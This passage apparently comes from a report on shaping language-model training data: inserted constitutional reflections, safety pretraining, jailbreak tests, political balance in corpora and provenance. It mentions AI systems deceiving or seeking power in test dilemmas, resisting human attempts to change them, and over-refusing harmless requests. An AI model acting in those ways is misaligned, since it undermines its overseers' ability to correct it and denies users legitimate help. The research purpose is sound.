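Next, a language model writes a reflection on each chosen document, using a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as dignity, honesty and the concentration of power. The researchers wrote the constitution with AI agents and modelled it closely on Claude's. Each reflection must be in the first person, refer to something specific in the text and cite any articles that apply. For a recipe, one short sentence is enough. For a forum post that calls a family vermin, the model might write, "I notice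 that comparing this family to pests makes hurting them sound reasonable," and cite the articles on dignity and hate speech. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 percent of the training text.

Software inserts each reflection at a random point in its document, after a marker that will later open the assistant's turns in conversation. The model that writes the reflection has only the text before that point, so it may comment on a satire before the joke becomes clear. Asheim, by contrast, wanted selectors to consider the whole work.

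The model then trains on the documents and the reflections in the usual way, except that it cannot use a reflection when predicting the rest of the document. It therefore learns to continue a racist pamphlet much as it would have without the reflection, but it also learns to continue in the reflection's voice.

Post-training has to give the assistant the voice of the added reflections, which the researchers call persona binding. They fine-tuned the model on 300,000 short conversations, 90% of them ordinary requests. The model that wrote the earlier reflections also wrote the answers in these conversations, using the same constitution and again including first-person reflections.

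People checked very few of these reflections, unlike the notes for *Mein Kampf*, which historians wrote. Six of the researchers reviewed 83 sample reflections and used their reviews to tune another language model as a judge. The judge's decisions to accept or reject a reflection matched theirs about 80 percent of the time. In a test on 5,000 documents, it accepted 95.4 percent of the reflections by the model chosen to write them. If the full set was similar, more than 2 million reflections would fail the project's standard.

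Writing the reflections took about 13,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, roughly twice as long as pretraining the largest model in the study. The amount of computing depends on the number of documents, not the size of the model being trained, so it would be a much smaller share of the total for a commercial model.

### What the notes changed

The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters and gave them all the same post-training. One used the unmodified text, and another did not learn from the documents scored as harmful. A third trained on reflections from the beginning, a fourth only in a late stage that replaced the normal end of pretraining, and a fifth did so both from the beginning and in the late stage.

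To test whether the models had learned the constitution, the researchers wrote 678 questions, each with four plausible actions, only one of which complies with it. The model trained on annotated text from the start chose correctly 66.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.2 percent for the unmodified model. On the hardest third of the questions, it led the unmodified model by about 18 points and the model trained on annotated text only later by about 14.

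A harder test used Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas about AI systems, which the reflections did not target. The model annotated from the start chose a risky action, such as deceiving someone or seeking power, about 18 points less often than the unmodified model. Filtering and late annotation produced no such improvement. Before the test, the researchers rechecked the labels that mark actions as risky and kept only the 43 percent they found clearly correct. The models ranked in the same order with the original labels.

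The models trained on annotated text from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other three models favoured learning and creativity. But the first group did worse than the unmodified model on dilemmas about resisting human attempts to change an AI system. The lower overall rate of risky choices hides this result, which a developer might not accept because many safety researchers consider this behaviour one of the most important to get right.

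Late annotation was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. All three annotated models resisted jailbreaks better than the unmodified and filtered models, and the late-annotated model did at least as well as the one annotated from the start. The annotated models did not refuse harmless requests noticeably more often.

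The comparison with filtering is weaker than it looks, because the classifier flagged many harmless pages. A more capable model rechecked 975 documents with the highest harm score, rating 61 percent of them benign and confirming only 2.7 percent as severe. The wrongly flagged pages included chemical safety sheets, source code and website ownership records. A filter based on these scores throws away a lot of useful text, and a more accurate one might have done better. Such mistakes do less harm with annotation, since a safety sheet flagged by accident stays in the corpus with a note that nothing is wrong.

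The form of the notes mattered too. In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers replaced the first-person reflections with third-person ones that made the same points and cited the same articles. The resulting models scored close to the unmodified model on the constitution questions and resisted jailbreaks only slightly better. Short summaries had much the same result. Critical editions normally use third-person notes, so this result seems to count against copying their format directly. However, the post-training answers were in the first person, which may have put the third-person notes at a disadvantage.

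The larger models' advantage on the dilemmas depended on that kind of match. It largely disappeared when the researchers kept the same post-training questions but used ordinary answers. Even with matching answers, the advantage appeared only after post-training. Just before post-training, the model trained on annotated text from the start made risky choices only 2.8 points less often than the unmodified model.

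Another test suggests that the model had nevertheless learned something from the reflections. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, then asked questions that the article applied to. The model trained on annotated text from the start still cited the article about a fifth as often as it had with full post-training. The model trained on unmodified text never cited it, because it had no other way to learn that the article existed.

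The values were also harder to remove than the refusals. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to suppress refusal, all the models became easy to jailbreak, but those trained on annotated text from the start still scored better than the others on the constitution questions and dilemmas. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened both values and refusals. Mixing in some of the original safety data, equal to 5 percent of the chemistry examples, restored both.

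These results come from one training run per model, and the published error bars do not cover variation between runs. The gap on the dilemmas in the larger models is big enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap was only about 2 points in the smaller models, so the evidence for better values comes mainly from a single pair of larger models.

### Rewriting and tagging unsafe text

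*Safety Pretraining* (2025), which supplied the harm classifier that the later project used, changed the text more heavily. It used a language model to rewrite mildly or moderately unsafe pages in forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures. It turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into essays on why the request is wrong.

One published example starts with a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The page includes the place and date, a description of the three victims' bodies and the fact that Americans bought such postcards as souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of history. The published opening omits the date, the place and the souvenir trade, and it adds the trees, although the mob used a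 lamp post. An annotator would have left the page as it was and put the parent's explanation beside it.

The researchers added these materials one at a time to models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety training, they trained each model further on mathematics problems, which tends to make models refuse less often, and then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded, percent |
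|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8 |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8 |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe pages | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with refusals and moral essays | 20.0 |

Keeping only the safest pages made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had not learned to recognise harmful requests. Each kind of added text then helped, though the amount of safety material also grew at every step.

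The project also used something close to the library association's prejudicial label. Software inserted a tag meaning "potentially unsafe" at about 5 percent of token positions in harmful pages. When the finished model generates text, a search procedure considers several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. With the tags and this procedure, the rate fell to about 8 percent. Adding the tags only during fine-tuning left it at about 30 percent.

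Such a tag gives no reasons, so a model that relies on it may avoid a subject altogether. But in the project's own test, the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the ordinary one on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. The paper's introduction does report a modest increase in refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the released safety-pretrained model refused 33.2 percent of harmless requests from two other test sets, while the researchers' own small models refused between 13.6 and 17.2 percent.

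Pretraining is probably not the main cause of the refusals of harmless requests. When the researchers gave the same base model their own post-training, it refused only 17.3 percent of those requests but became easier to jailbreak. Part of the released model's safety therefore seems to have come from refusing more often in general. A developer who reports only how many attacks a model resists would count those extra refusals as an improvement.

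### Early or late

Starting early costs more because it requires a new base model. Tice and colleagues found that their good examples worked almost as well when added only at the end of training as when used throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that late annotation had almost no effect on the model's values. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* used the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from the 2025 project and found that the best time to introduce them depended on how the model generated its answers.

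| Study | Text before the change | What the researchers then added | Main test | Best time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Ordinary web text | Documents about AI systems choosing well | Choices in similar situations | Beginning or very end, with similar results |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | Ordinary web text | Reflections on existing pages | Constitution questions, new dilemmas and jailbreaks | Beginning for values; late is enough for jailbreaks |
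| *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* | Only pages rated safe | Rewritten unsafe pages, refusals and tags | Harmful requests | After 20 to 60 percent of training, or at the beginning if the tags guide generation |

Post-training may explain much of the disagreement between Tice and colleagues and the annotation project. Tice and colleagues post-trained on a standard set of conversations unrelated to their documents. In the annotation project, the early start lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas with ordinary answers. If that holds more generally, Tice and colleagues could have missed a benefit of starting early because their post-training did not bring it out.

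The two kinds of text also seem to work differently. The documents by Tice and colleagues affected the base model most, and post-training reduced their effect. The reflections barely changed the base model's choices, and their effect appeared after post-training. One explanation is that stories about AI systems change what a model expects of any AI, which takes relatively little text, while reflections scattered across millions of pages build up a character that the assistant can later adopt, which may take longer.

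The tests differed in how closely they resembled the training text. Even the questions Tice and colleagues held back were fairly close to their documents. A comment on a web page about fraud is much further from a dilemma about an AI system hiding fabricated results. Late training may be enough to teach a response to familiar situations but not to unfamiliar ones. The jailbreak results fit this explanation, since post-training included direct practice with harmful requests. The results on the constitution questions fit it less well, because late annotation had little effect even though the reflections cited the same articles.

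Late annotation also changed what the model trained on. It trained only on the reflections, with the documents as context, whereas Tice and colleagues trained on whole documents mixed with ordinary text. The annotation project has some evidence that this difference matters. When its researchers trained a small model with annotations from the start, but not on the harmful documents themselves, it did hardly better on the constitution questions than the unmodified model. A late stage that included ordinary text might therefore work better than the one they tried.

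Scale is a weaker explanation. Starting early beat starting late on the dilemmas by about 4 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter models and by 19 points in the larger ones, which also trained on five times as much text. But Tice and colleagues found almost no advantage in models more than twice as large as those, trained on slightly more text. If size alone produced the benefit, it should have been easy to see in their models.

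The third study trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. With ordinary generation, the base models were safest when the safety material was introduced after 20 or 60 percent of training, and least safe when they were trained only on safe pages throughout. After further training on mathematics, introducing the material at 20 percent worked best. When the tags guided generation, introducing it at the beginning was generally best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tags meant. But even then, models that received the material later were better at resisting jailbreaks that add optimised strings of text to a request.

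*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites that study as evidence that earlier safety interventions make models more robust, but the study only partly supports this. It also does not show when to annotate an ordinary corpus, because its models were trained only on safe pages until the safety material was introduced. A later start therefore also delayed their first exposure to harmful subjects and reduced the total amount of safety text. The study tested whether models comply with harmful requests, and on that measure the annotation project did not find an early start necessary either.

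The annotation project's conclusions changed as its tests improved. In an earlier post on *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the researchers reported that their small model annotated from the start was the hardest to jailbreak. Readers asked for error bars and pointed out that early annotation's lead over late annotation came mainly from one test on which most models already scored near zero. The researchers agreed that the tests were too easy to settle the question. With harder tests and larger models, late annotation did as well or better against jailbreaks, and starting early helped on the dilemmas instead.

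A developer with a finished base model can reasonably try adding a late stage of training on annotated text first. In the annotation project, this stage took about 1,900 hours of computing, versus 6,300 for a full pretraining run, and most of the 1,900 hours went to processing padding that better software could avoid. But jailbreak tests alone would have made the late stage look as good as annotating from the start of pretraining, so the developer would also need to test the model's choices in situations that neither the annotations nor the post-training covered.

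## Balance between viewpoints

Few readers would mind a note explaining why a racist pamphlet is wrong, but notes on articles about taxation or abortion would be more controversial, because whoever wrote them would have to take a side. A developer who does not want to judge political writing can leave it without notes and control only how much of each view goes into the training data. The developer still needs a rule for how much is fair. Encyclopedia editors and broadcasters have tried several rules, and all have met serious objections.

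### Due weight at Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteer editors follow a policy called the neutral point of view. Under the original wording, editors were to write text that "essentially rational" supporters and opponents of an idea could both accept. Under the current, more specific wording, an article should cover every significant view that reliable sources have published and give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. Wikipedians call this due weight. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view doesn't affect how much space it should get.

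Editors can usually support a majority view from standard reference works, and they can name prominent people who hold a significant minority view. They leave out the view of a tiny minority, except in an article about that view. The article on the Earth therefore does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, which has its own article. Editors state undisputed facts directly and attribute opinions to the people who hold them.

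Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects in *Revive the original neutrality policy* (2025) that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so an encyclopedia that decides this in advance has already taken sides. He wants articles on contentious subjects to hide their writers' opinions completely, even where one side dominates universities and the press. He cites the article on Yahweh, which describes the God of the Bible as an ancient deity of weather and war at the head of a pantheon. Sanger says that many religious Bible scholars disagree and that the article leaves out their view. He also cites the origin of Covid-19. In June 2025, Wikipedia still stated that no evidence supported a laboratory leak, although he says many scientists considered one plausible.

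Sanger accepts that an encyclopedia cannot represent every crank's views, so his rule also needs a test of which views count. He complains that the current policy ignores how common a view is among the public. If popularity counted for more, religious views would get more space, but so would astrology. His lab-leak example is harder to answer, because expert opinion can change faster than the sources editors rely on.

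Even people who accept due weight disagree about how to apply it. In November 2025, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the site's "Gaza genocide" article for stating as fact that Israel was committing genocide, a claim he considered contested. Many editors replied that the article reflected the scholarship.

These judgements reach language models directly, because many developers include Wikipedia in their corpora.

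### Due impartiality at the BBC

The BBC's charter requires it to provide impartial news. The standard in its editorial guidelines is "due" impartiality, which is impartiality adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and the audience's expectations. Producers do not have to give opposing views equal time, and they can balance a programme with others in the same series.

The word "due" is partly meant to prevent false balance, in which a journalist presents a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as if experts were evenly divided. Climate reporting is the standard example. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain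 it, although scientists were far from evenly divided.

The BBC Trust, which then governed the corporation, warned against false balance in its 2011 policy on science reporting. But in August 2017, the former finance minister Nigel Lawson falsely said on BBC radio that average world temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The broadcasting regulator ruled that the programme had broken Ofcom's accuracy rules by not challenging him enough. In 2018, the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a climate change denier to make a report impartial. The guidance still left room for sceptics in debates about what governments should do, where people disagree partly about costs and values.

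A larger dispute began in November 2025, when the *Daily Telegraph* published a memo in which Michael Prescott, a former BBC adviser on editorial standards, alleged that the BBC's coverage of Donald Trump, Gaza and transgender issues was biased. His most damaging example was a 2024 documentary that joined two parts of a Trump speech, spoken more than 50 minutes apart, so that Trump appeared to tell his supporters directly to march on the Capitol and fight. The director-general and the head of news resigned. The BBC apologised for the edit but denied that it was institutionally biased, and Trump sued it in December.

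Adding a pro-Trump programme would not have corrected that edit. Similarly, counting the documents in a corpus that support each side does not show whether any of them quotes people honestly.

### The Fairness Doctrine

From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required American radio and television stations to be balanced. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011), a station had to spend a reasonable share of its airtime on controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a fair hearing. It had to find suitable people to present those views, and give them free airtime if nobody would sponsor them. The FCC considered whether a station had acted reasonably and in good faith, without judging which view was right. In the worst cases, a station could lose its licence.

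The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. Red Lion, a Pennsylvania station, had broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on the author Fred Cook. The station then refused to let Cook reply. The court reasoned that there were too few radio frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government could require those who had them to share. It also said it would reconsider if the doctrine turned out to reduce coverage of public issues.

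Nearly all enforcement of the FCC's fairness doctrine concerned the duty to air opposing views, and stations rarely got into trouble for covering too few controversial issues. A cautious station could therefore protect itself by avoiding controversy, which critics called a chilling effect. The FCC concluded in a 1985 review that this had happened, and it abolished the doctrine two years later.

Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, give examples of how people used the Fairness Doctrine. The Democratic Party ordered 50,000 copies of a book by Cook and helped him file complaints, after which most stations dropped Hargis. The Nixon White House threatened the television networks with complaints. Before a California referendum on recycling bottles, supporters wired 500 stations to demand free airtime from any that ran the drinks industry's advertisements, and two-thirds of the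 stations refused the advertisements. The news presenter Dan Rather recalled that when he worked at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, the radio journalists discussed how the FCC might react to a report, while the newspaper's journalists had no such worry.

Hazlett and Sosa also found that news and talk programmes increased sharply after deregulation, which they consider powerful evidence of a chilling effect. Part of the increase probably had other causes. Music listeners were moving to FM, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast, and the number of stations was growing. An increase in talk also does not show that listeners heard more than one side of an issue. The doctrine's defenders blame its repeal for the rise of one-sided political radio.

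Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, described free reply time as a tax on controversial speech. A similar rule for corpora would probably have a similar effect. If a developer had to match every partisan document with an opposing one, the easiest way to comply would be to delete all partisan documents. The model would then know little about politics, but people would still ask it political questions.

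### Measuring the political content of a corpus

Applying any rule about the proportions of different viewpoints requires measuring them. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Tanise Ceron and three co-authors, measures political content in the training data of three families of open models. The researchers drew random samples of about 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the main pretraining dataset of Olmo 3, and about 200,000 from each of the other large datasets. They excluded collections of code and mathematics and removed non-English text.

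Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Their instructions were to consider partisan vocabulary, such as "death tax" or "corporate welfare", the positions a document took, and what it left out. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the document got the other model's partisan label.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning, percent | Right-leaning, percent | Ratio |
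|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

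Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. Post-training data contained less political text than pretraining data, but what it did contain was more one-sided.

"Left" and "right" here follow American party politics. In the researchers' scheme for checking the labels, support for environmental protection counts as left-leaning and support for free markets as right-leaning. The categories therefore mix questions of value with questions on which one side may have better evidence, so a skewed ratio does not by itself prove that a corpus is unfair.

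The researchers also measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and policing. For each issue, they calculated

$$S = \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

where $s$ is the number of documents that support a policy and $o$ the number that oppose it. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, a score of −0.09.

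To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and collected 30 answers to each version. They then compared each model's eight scores with the eight scores for its training data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and the reported 0.88 is the average over seven comparisons.

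### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Each comparison uses only eight points. For Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, the correlation is 0.88, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and the Pile, it is 0.66, and the interval includes zero, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

The datasets also resemble one another, so a model's scores will match datasets it never trained on. If $r_{ab}$ is the correlation between two lists of scores $a$ and $b$, and $r_{bc}$ the correlation between $b$ and a third list $c$, then the correlation between $a$ and $c$ can't fall below a certain limit:

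$$r_{ac} \geq r_{ab}\, r_{bc} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{ab}^2)(1 - r_{bc}^2)}$$

Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, and RefinedWeb correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.956. Together, these imply a correlation of at least 0.70 between Falcon 2 and Dolma 3, even though Falcon's developers did not use Dolma 3. A strong correlation between a model and a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model got its views from that dataset.

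A common cause could also explain why the training data and the model lean the same way. Many people in rich democracies favour environmental protection and public healthcare, so almost any collection of their writing would lean that way, and so might the preferences of the people who do post-training. The classification of the documents is not fully independent either, because it was done by language models that may share the leanings under study. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is a correlation and does not show how much changing the data would change a model.

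Other researchers sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that every model it tested was economically left-leaning and socially libertarian. It suggested that training data was the likely reason but did not test this. However, Olmo 3 shows the same general pattern before and after post-training, so post-training is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Experiments with partisan text

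Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, ran an early experiment that varied the political leaning of the training text. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, and removed posts that a classifier labeled hateful. They then further trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words, on each of the six collections. Finally, they gave the models the Political Compass test, which uses responses to 62 statements to calculate a social and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

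The models generally shifted in the political direction of the text they were trained on. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most other changes were small. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.6 points on average and news text by 0.6, perhaps because people on Reddit argue more about social issues. Training RoBERTa for longer on more partisan text did not push it to either extreme.

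Feng and colleagues also divided their text into material from before and after Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, so a developer who updates a corpus with recent pages may change the model's politics without intending to.

The models' political leanings slightly affected their performance on practical tasks. When the researchers trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, accuracy in detecting attacks on Black people ranged from 88.0 percent for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts to 89.9 percent for the one trained on left-leaning news. The right-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting attacks on white people. In detecting misinformation, both left- and right-leaning versions were less sensitive to false claims from outlets that shared their leaning.

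This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, because the starting model and the test stayed the same. But the models were small and old, and they were trained on the partisan text after ordinary pretraining. Critics have also faulted the Political Compass for vague statements and unclear scoring.

Later tests have mostly changed models after pretraining too. Ceron and colleagues cite studies in which further training made models slightly less left-leaning, and one in which a change made in one language carried over into others. In the cheese experiment, the documents praising America also changed some models' political answers. A more direct test would train the same model from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political mix, which Ceron and colleagues leave to future work.

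### Balancing Dolma 3

The sample from Dolma 3 contains 18,196 left-leaning and 10,260 right-leaning documents. A developer who wanted equal numbers could drop 7,936 of the left-leaning documents, or 44 percent. The developer could instead keep every document and give each right-leaning one a weight of 1.77. Either change would affect only a small part of the corpus, because the classifier labeled 94 percent of the documents neutral.

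Both remedies assume that the classifier counted correctly. On a test set of news articles with labels from human annotators, it found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. These percentages are its recall. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates, the true ratio is

$$\frac{18{,}196 / 0.59}{10{,}260 / 0.75} \approx \frac{30{,}841}{13{,}680} \approx 2.25$$

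On a second test set, taken from an earlier version of Dolma's web documents, recall was 81 and 89 percent, which would make the ratio 1.95. Ceron and colleagues also compared the datasets by news outlet, using 94 American sites whose leaning they labelled from the sites' articles. Dolma 3 had about 5.5 times as many documents from left-leaning outlets as from right-leaning ones.

| Method of measurement | Left-to-right ratio | Left-leaning documents to drop, percent |
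|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own count | 1.77 | 44 |
| Corrected for recall on web documents | 1.95 | 49 |
| Corrected for recall on news | 2.25 | 56 |
| News outlets only | 5.5 | 82 |

The researchers' confidence interval for the first ratio, 1.73 to 1.82, accounts only for random sampling error and is much narrower than the differences between methods.

The correction for recall also does not account for neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labeled partisan. The neutral group has about 445,000 documents. If the number of neutral documents mislabeled as left-leaning were even 1 percent of that, about 4,450 of the 18,196 documents labeled left-leaning would be errors. Removing them, and assuming no similar errors on the right, would lower the uncorrected ratio to 1.34.

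If the recall on news is right, the sample would contain about 17,160 more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, but the classifier found only 18,196 of the left-leaning documents. To make the numbers equal, the developer would have to delete 94 percent of the ones it found. Nearly all the remaining left-leaning documents would be ones the classifier had missed, which are probably less openly partisan, so the corpus would lose most of the left's explicit arguments.

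A single weight can also overcorrect one issue while undercorrecting another. In RefinedWeb, the weight for right-leaning documents would be 2.27. If it applied to every document that takes the right-leaning position on an issue, documents supporting environmental protection would still outnumber those opposing it by 1.7 to 1. But on migration, where the two sides were nearly equal in number before weighting, documents supporting restrictions would outnumber those against them by 1.9 to 1. A developer could set a weight for each issue instead, but would then have to choose the issues and decide what to do with a document that discusses several.

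A developer can balance viewpoints by number of documents or by number of tokens. Equal numbers of documents can still give one side far more text. Training averages the loss over tokens, so a long essay usually influences a model more than a short post does.

### Four possible targets

Even with better measurement, a developer would still have to choose which ratio to aim for. The choice affects both factual questions that scientists have settled, such as whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and contested moral questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. In a hypothetical corpus, 90 percent of the documents that take a position on warming say people are the main cause, and 70 percent of those that take a position on abortion say it should be legal. Public agreement with each view, also hypothetical, is 60 percent in surveys. The table shows the share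 of documents that would support each view under four targets.

| Target | People are the main cause of warming, percent | Abortion should be legal, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | 50 | 50 |
| Public opinion | 60 | 60 |
| Due weight | Close to 100 | No agreed figure |
| No adjustment | 90 | 70 |

Including equal numbers of documents from each side produces false balance on global warming. It is more defensible on abortion, where a developer may want to avoid favouring either side. But many people would allow abortion up to a certain point in pregnancy or in certain circumstances, and dividing the documents into two groups hides these positions. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal balance, arguing that treating all opinions equally could mean including defences of Nazism. They would rather developers document what their corpora contain.

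Matching public opinion is more appealing for moral questions, where experts have no special authority, than for physics, where public opinion is a poor guide. Developers would also have to choose which public to match, since a model may have users in both Ireland and Nigeria. And they may not want to reproduce a majority's view of a minority's rights.

Due weight works well for global warming, because the relevant experts largely agree and have published their evidence. For abortion, an editor can use it to decide which arguments to include, but not how much of the corpus each side should get. Sanger's objection is strongest here, because if "reliable sources" means universities and major newspapers, due weight gives their moral views extra influence on a question their expertise does not settle.

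Making no adjustment saves work, and the developer doesn't have to justify a chosen proportion. But the crawler and the filters then determine the proportion of each viewpoint in the pretraining text. In this example, the resulting balance happens to be tolerable on warming, but it could be badly wrong on a subject where enthusiasts or sellers write most of the text, such as a fashionable diet.

A developer could combine the targets, using due weight for factual questions and something closer to equal treatment for moral ones. The BBC does roughly this when it separates the causes of climate change from the policies for dealing with it. Someone would then have to classify each question as factual or moral. The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 was partly about whether the question was still open, so people would still have disagreed about how to apply a mixed rule to it.

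### Whether a balanced corpus gives a balanced model

An idealised model trained on equal numbers of documents for and against a policy would argue each side half the time, rather than write balanced answers. A broadcaster can balance one programme with another because listeners may hear both, but a chatbot has to balance views within a single answer, as an encyclopedia article does. A model is more likely to learn this from text that explains several views fairly than from opposing polemics.

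Small changes in proportion may also make no visible difference. Suppose a developer sets a model to always give its most probable answer. If 64 percent of the relevant text favours one side, as a ratio of 1.77 implies, the model gives that side's answer. It still does so at 51 percent, but switches to the other side's answer at 49 percent. Models usually choose with some randomness, which would make the change less abrupt, but their output does not have to match the proportions in the corpus.

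A model also uses style to predict what comes next. If a corpus has 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning documents, and 600 of the left-leaning ones but only 200 of the right-leaning ones use the calm, explanatory prose of an assistant, then 75 percent of the documents in that style lean left even though the whole corpus is balanced. To correct this, the developer would have to look for right-leaning writing in the same style, or left-leaning writing in others.

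Post-training can give a balanced base model a political bias. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that some bias is unavoidable, because training a model to be harmless and honest favours values associated with the left. The argument depends heavily on what counts as harm, since a developer who included harm to unborn children or to religious communities would train a rather different assistant. The paper does identify a real problem for anyone who relies on the corpus alone for balance, because instructions that never mention politics can still have political effects.

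Another option is to keep the partisan models separate and combine their judgements. Feng and colleagues did this with their left-leaning and right-leaning versions and detected misinformation with 90.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88.6 percent for the best single version. Combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so the gain may not come from the mix of viewpoints. The method also suits yes-or-no judgements better than conversation.

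Developers can test balance more directly in a model's answers than in its corpus. They could ask the model to make the best case for each side of a dispute, then have people who hold each view judge whether they would make that case themselves. This is close to Wikipedia's original standard of text that both supporters and opponents can accept. If opponents of abortion find that the model caricatures their position, the corpus may need more of their best writing, even if both sides already have the same number of documents.

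## Records of where text came from

A developer who wants more of one side's best writing has to know who wrote the documents already in the corpus. Most pipelines keep little of that information. A web page has an address, usually a date, sometimes an author, and links to the pages it responds to, but developers often reduce the page to plain text before training. Archivists call information about who made a text, in what setting, and how it reached the collection its provenance, and they have argued about how to preserve it since the nineteenth century.

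### How archives keep records in context

Archives arrange records by the person or office that created them, whereas libraries arrange books by subject. French and Dutch archivists developed this practice in the nineteenth century, and the British and American governments adopted it early in the twentieth. Archivists keep each creator's records separate from everyone else's and leave the files in the order the creator gave them.

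The order of documents in a file can hold evidence that no single document does. For example, a city housing office might have turned a family down in 1950 and written to them that there was a shortage of flats. In the office's file, that letter comes after a list of empty flats and a councillor's note objecting to the family's religion. If an archivist moved the letter to a folder on housing shortages, later readers would believe the excuse, even though the letter's wording hadn't changed.

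Pretraining routinely separates documents in this way. Filters evaluate each page separately, and developers usually shuffle the pages that remain. A model may learn from the letter and the note thousands of steps apart, with no sign that they belong together.

Early archivists saw themselves as impartial guardians of evidence. Emily Maemura, who studies web archives at the University of Illinois, described in 2026 how the profession came to doubt this, and applied the lesson to AI training data. She draws on Verne Harris, who called what researchers can see in the government archives of apartheid South Africa "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver". Officials destroyed some records on purpose and others by accident, and archivists then kept only part of the rest.

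Maemura also uses an example from the archival scholar Tom Nesmith to show how much a full account of provenance can include. The fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept a journal on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. A traditional catalogue entry would name Steinbruck and his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith adds the Aboriginal communities who already wrote on birchbark, Steinbruck's marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that looked after the journal, and the editors and translators who turned it into a coffee-table book in 1999. All of these affected the text people read today. A crawler that downloaded the text would save a web address and perhaps one name.

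### Datasheets, licences and the people in the data

AI researchers have designed their own forms for describing datasets. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, modelled on the sheets that electronics manufacturers supply with each component to describe how it behaves and what it is for. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers explain why it exists, who paid for it, how they collected the material, whether people consented and who will maintain it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018, which are specific to language data and record who was speaking or writing, in which variety of a language and in what situation, and who labelled the results. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traces the sources, creators and licences of existing datasets.

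Maemura criticises the Initiative most sharply. She argues that its papers treat a creator mainly as a copyright holder who grants licences, and that the Initiative looks for a single holder. The papers hardly mention the workers who annotate data. She thinks this is because lawsuits and regulators threaten developers more immediately than ethical complaints do. The criticism applies much less to data statements, which include information about speakers and annotators.

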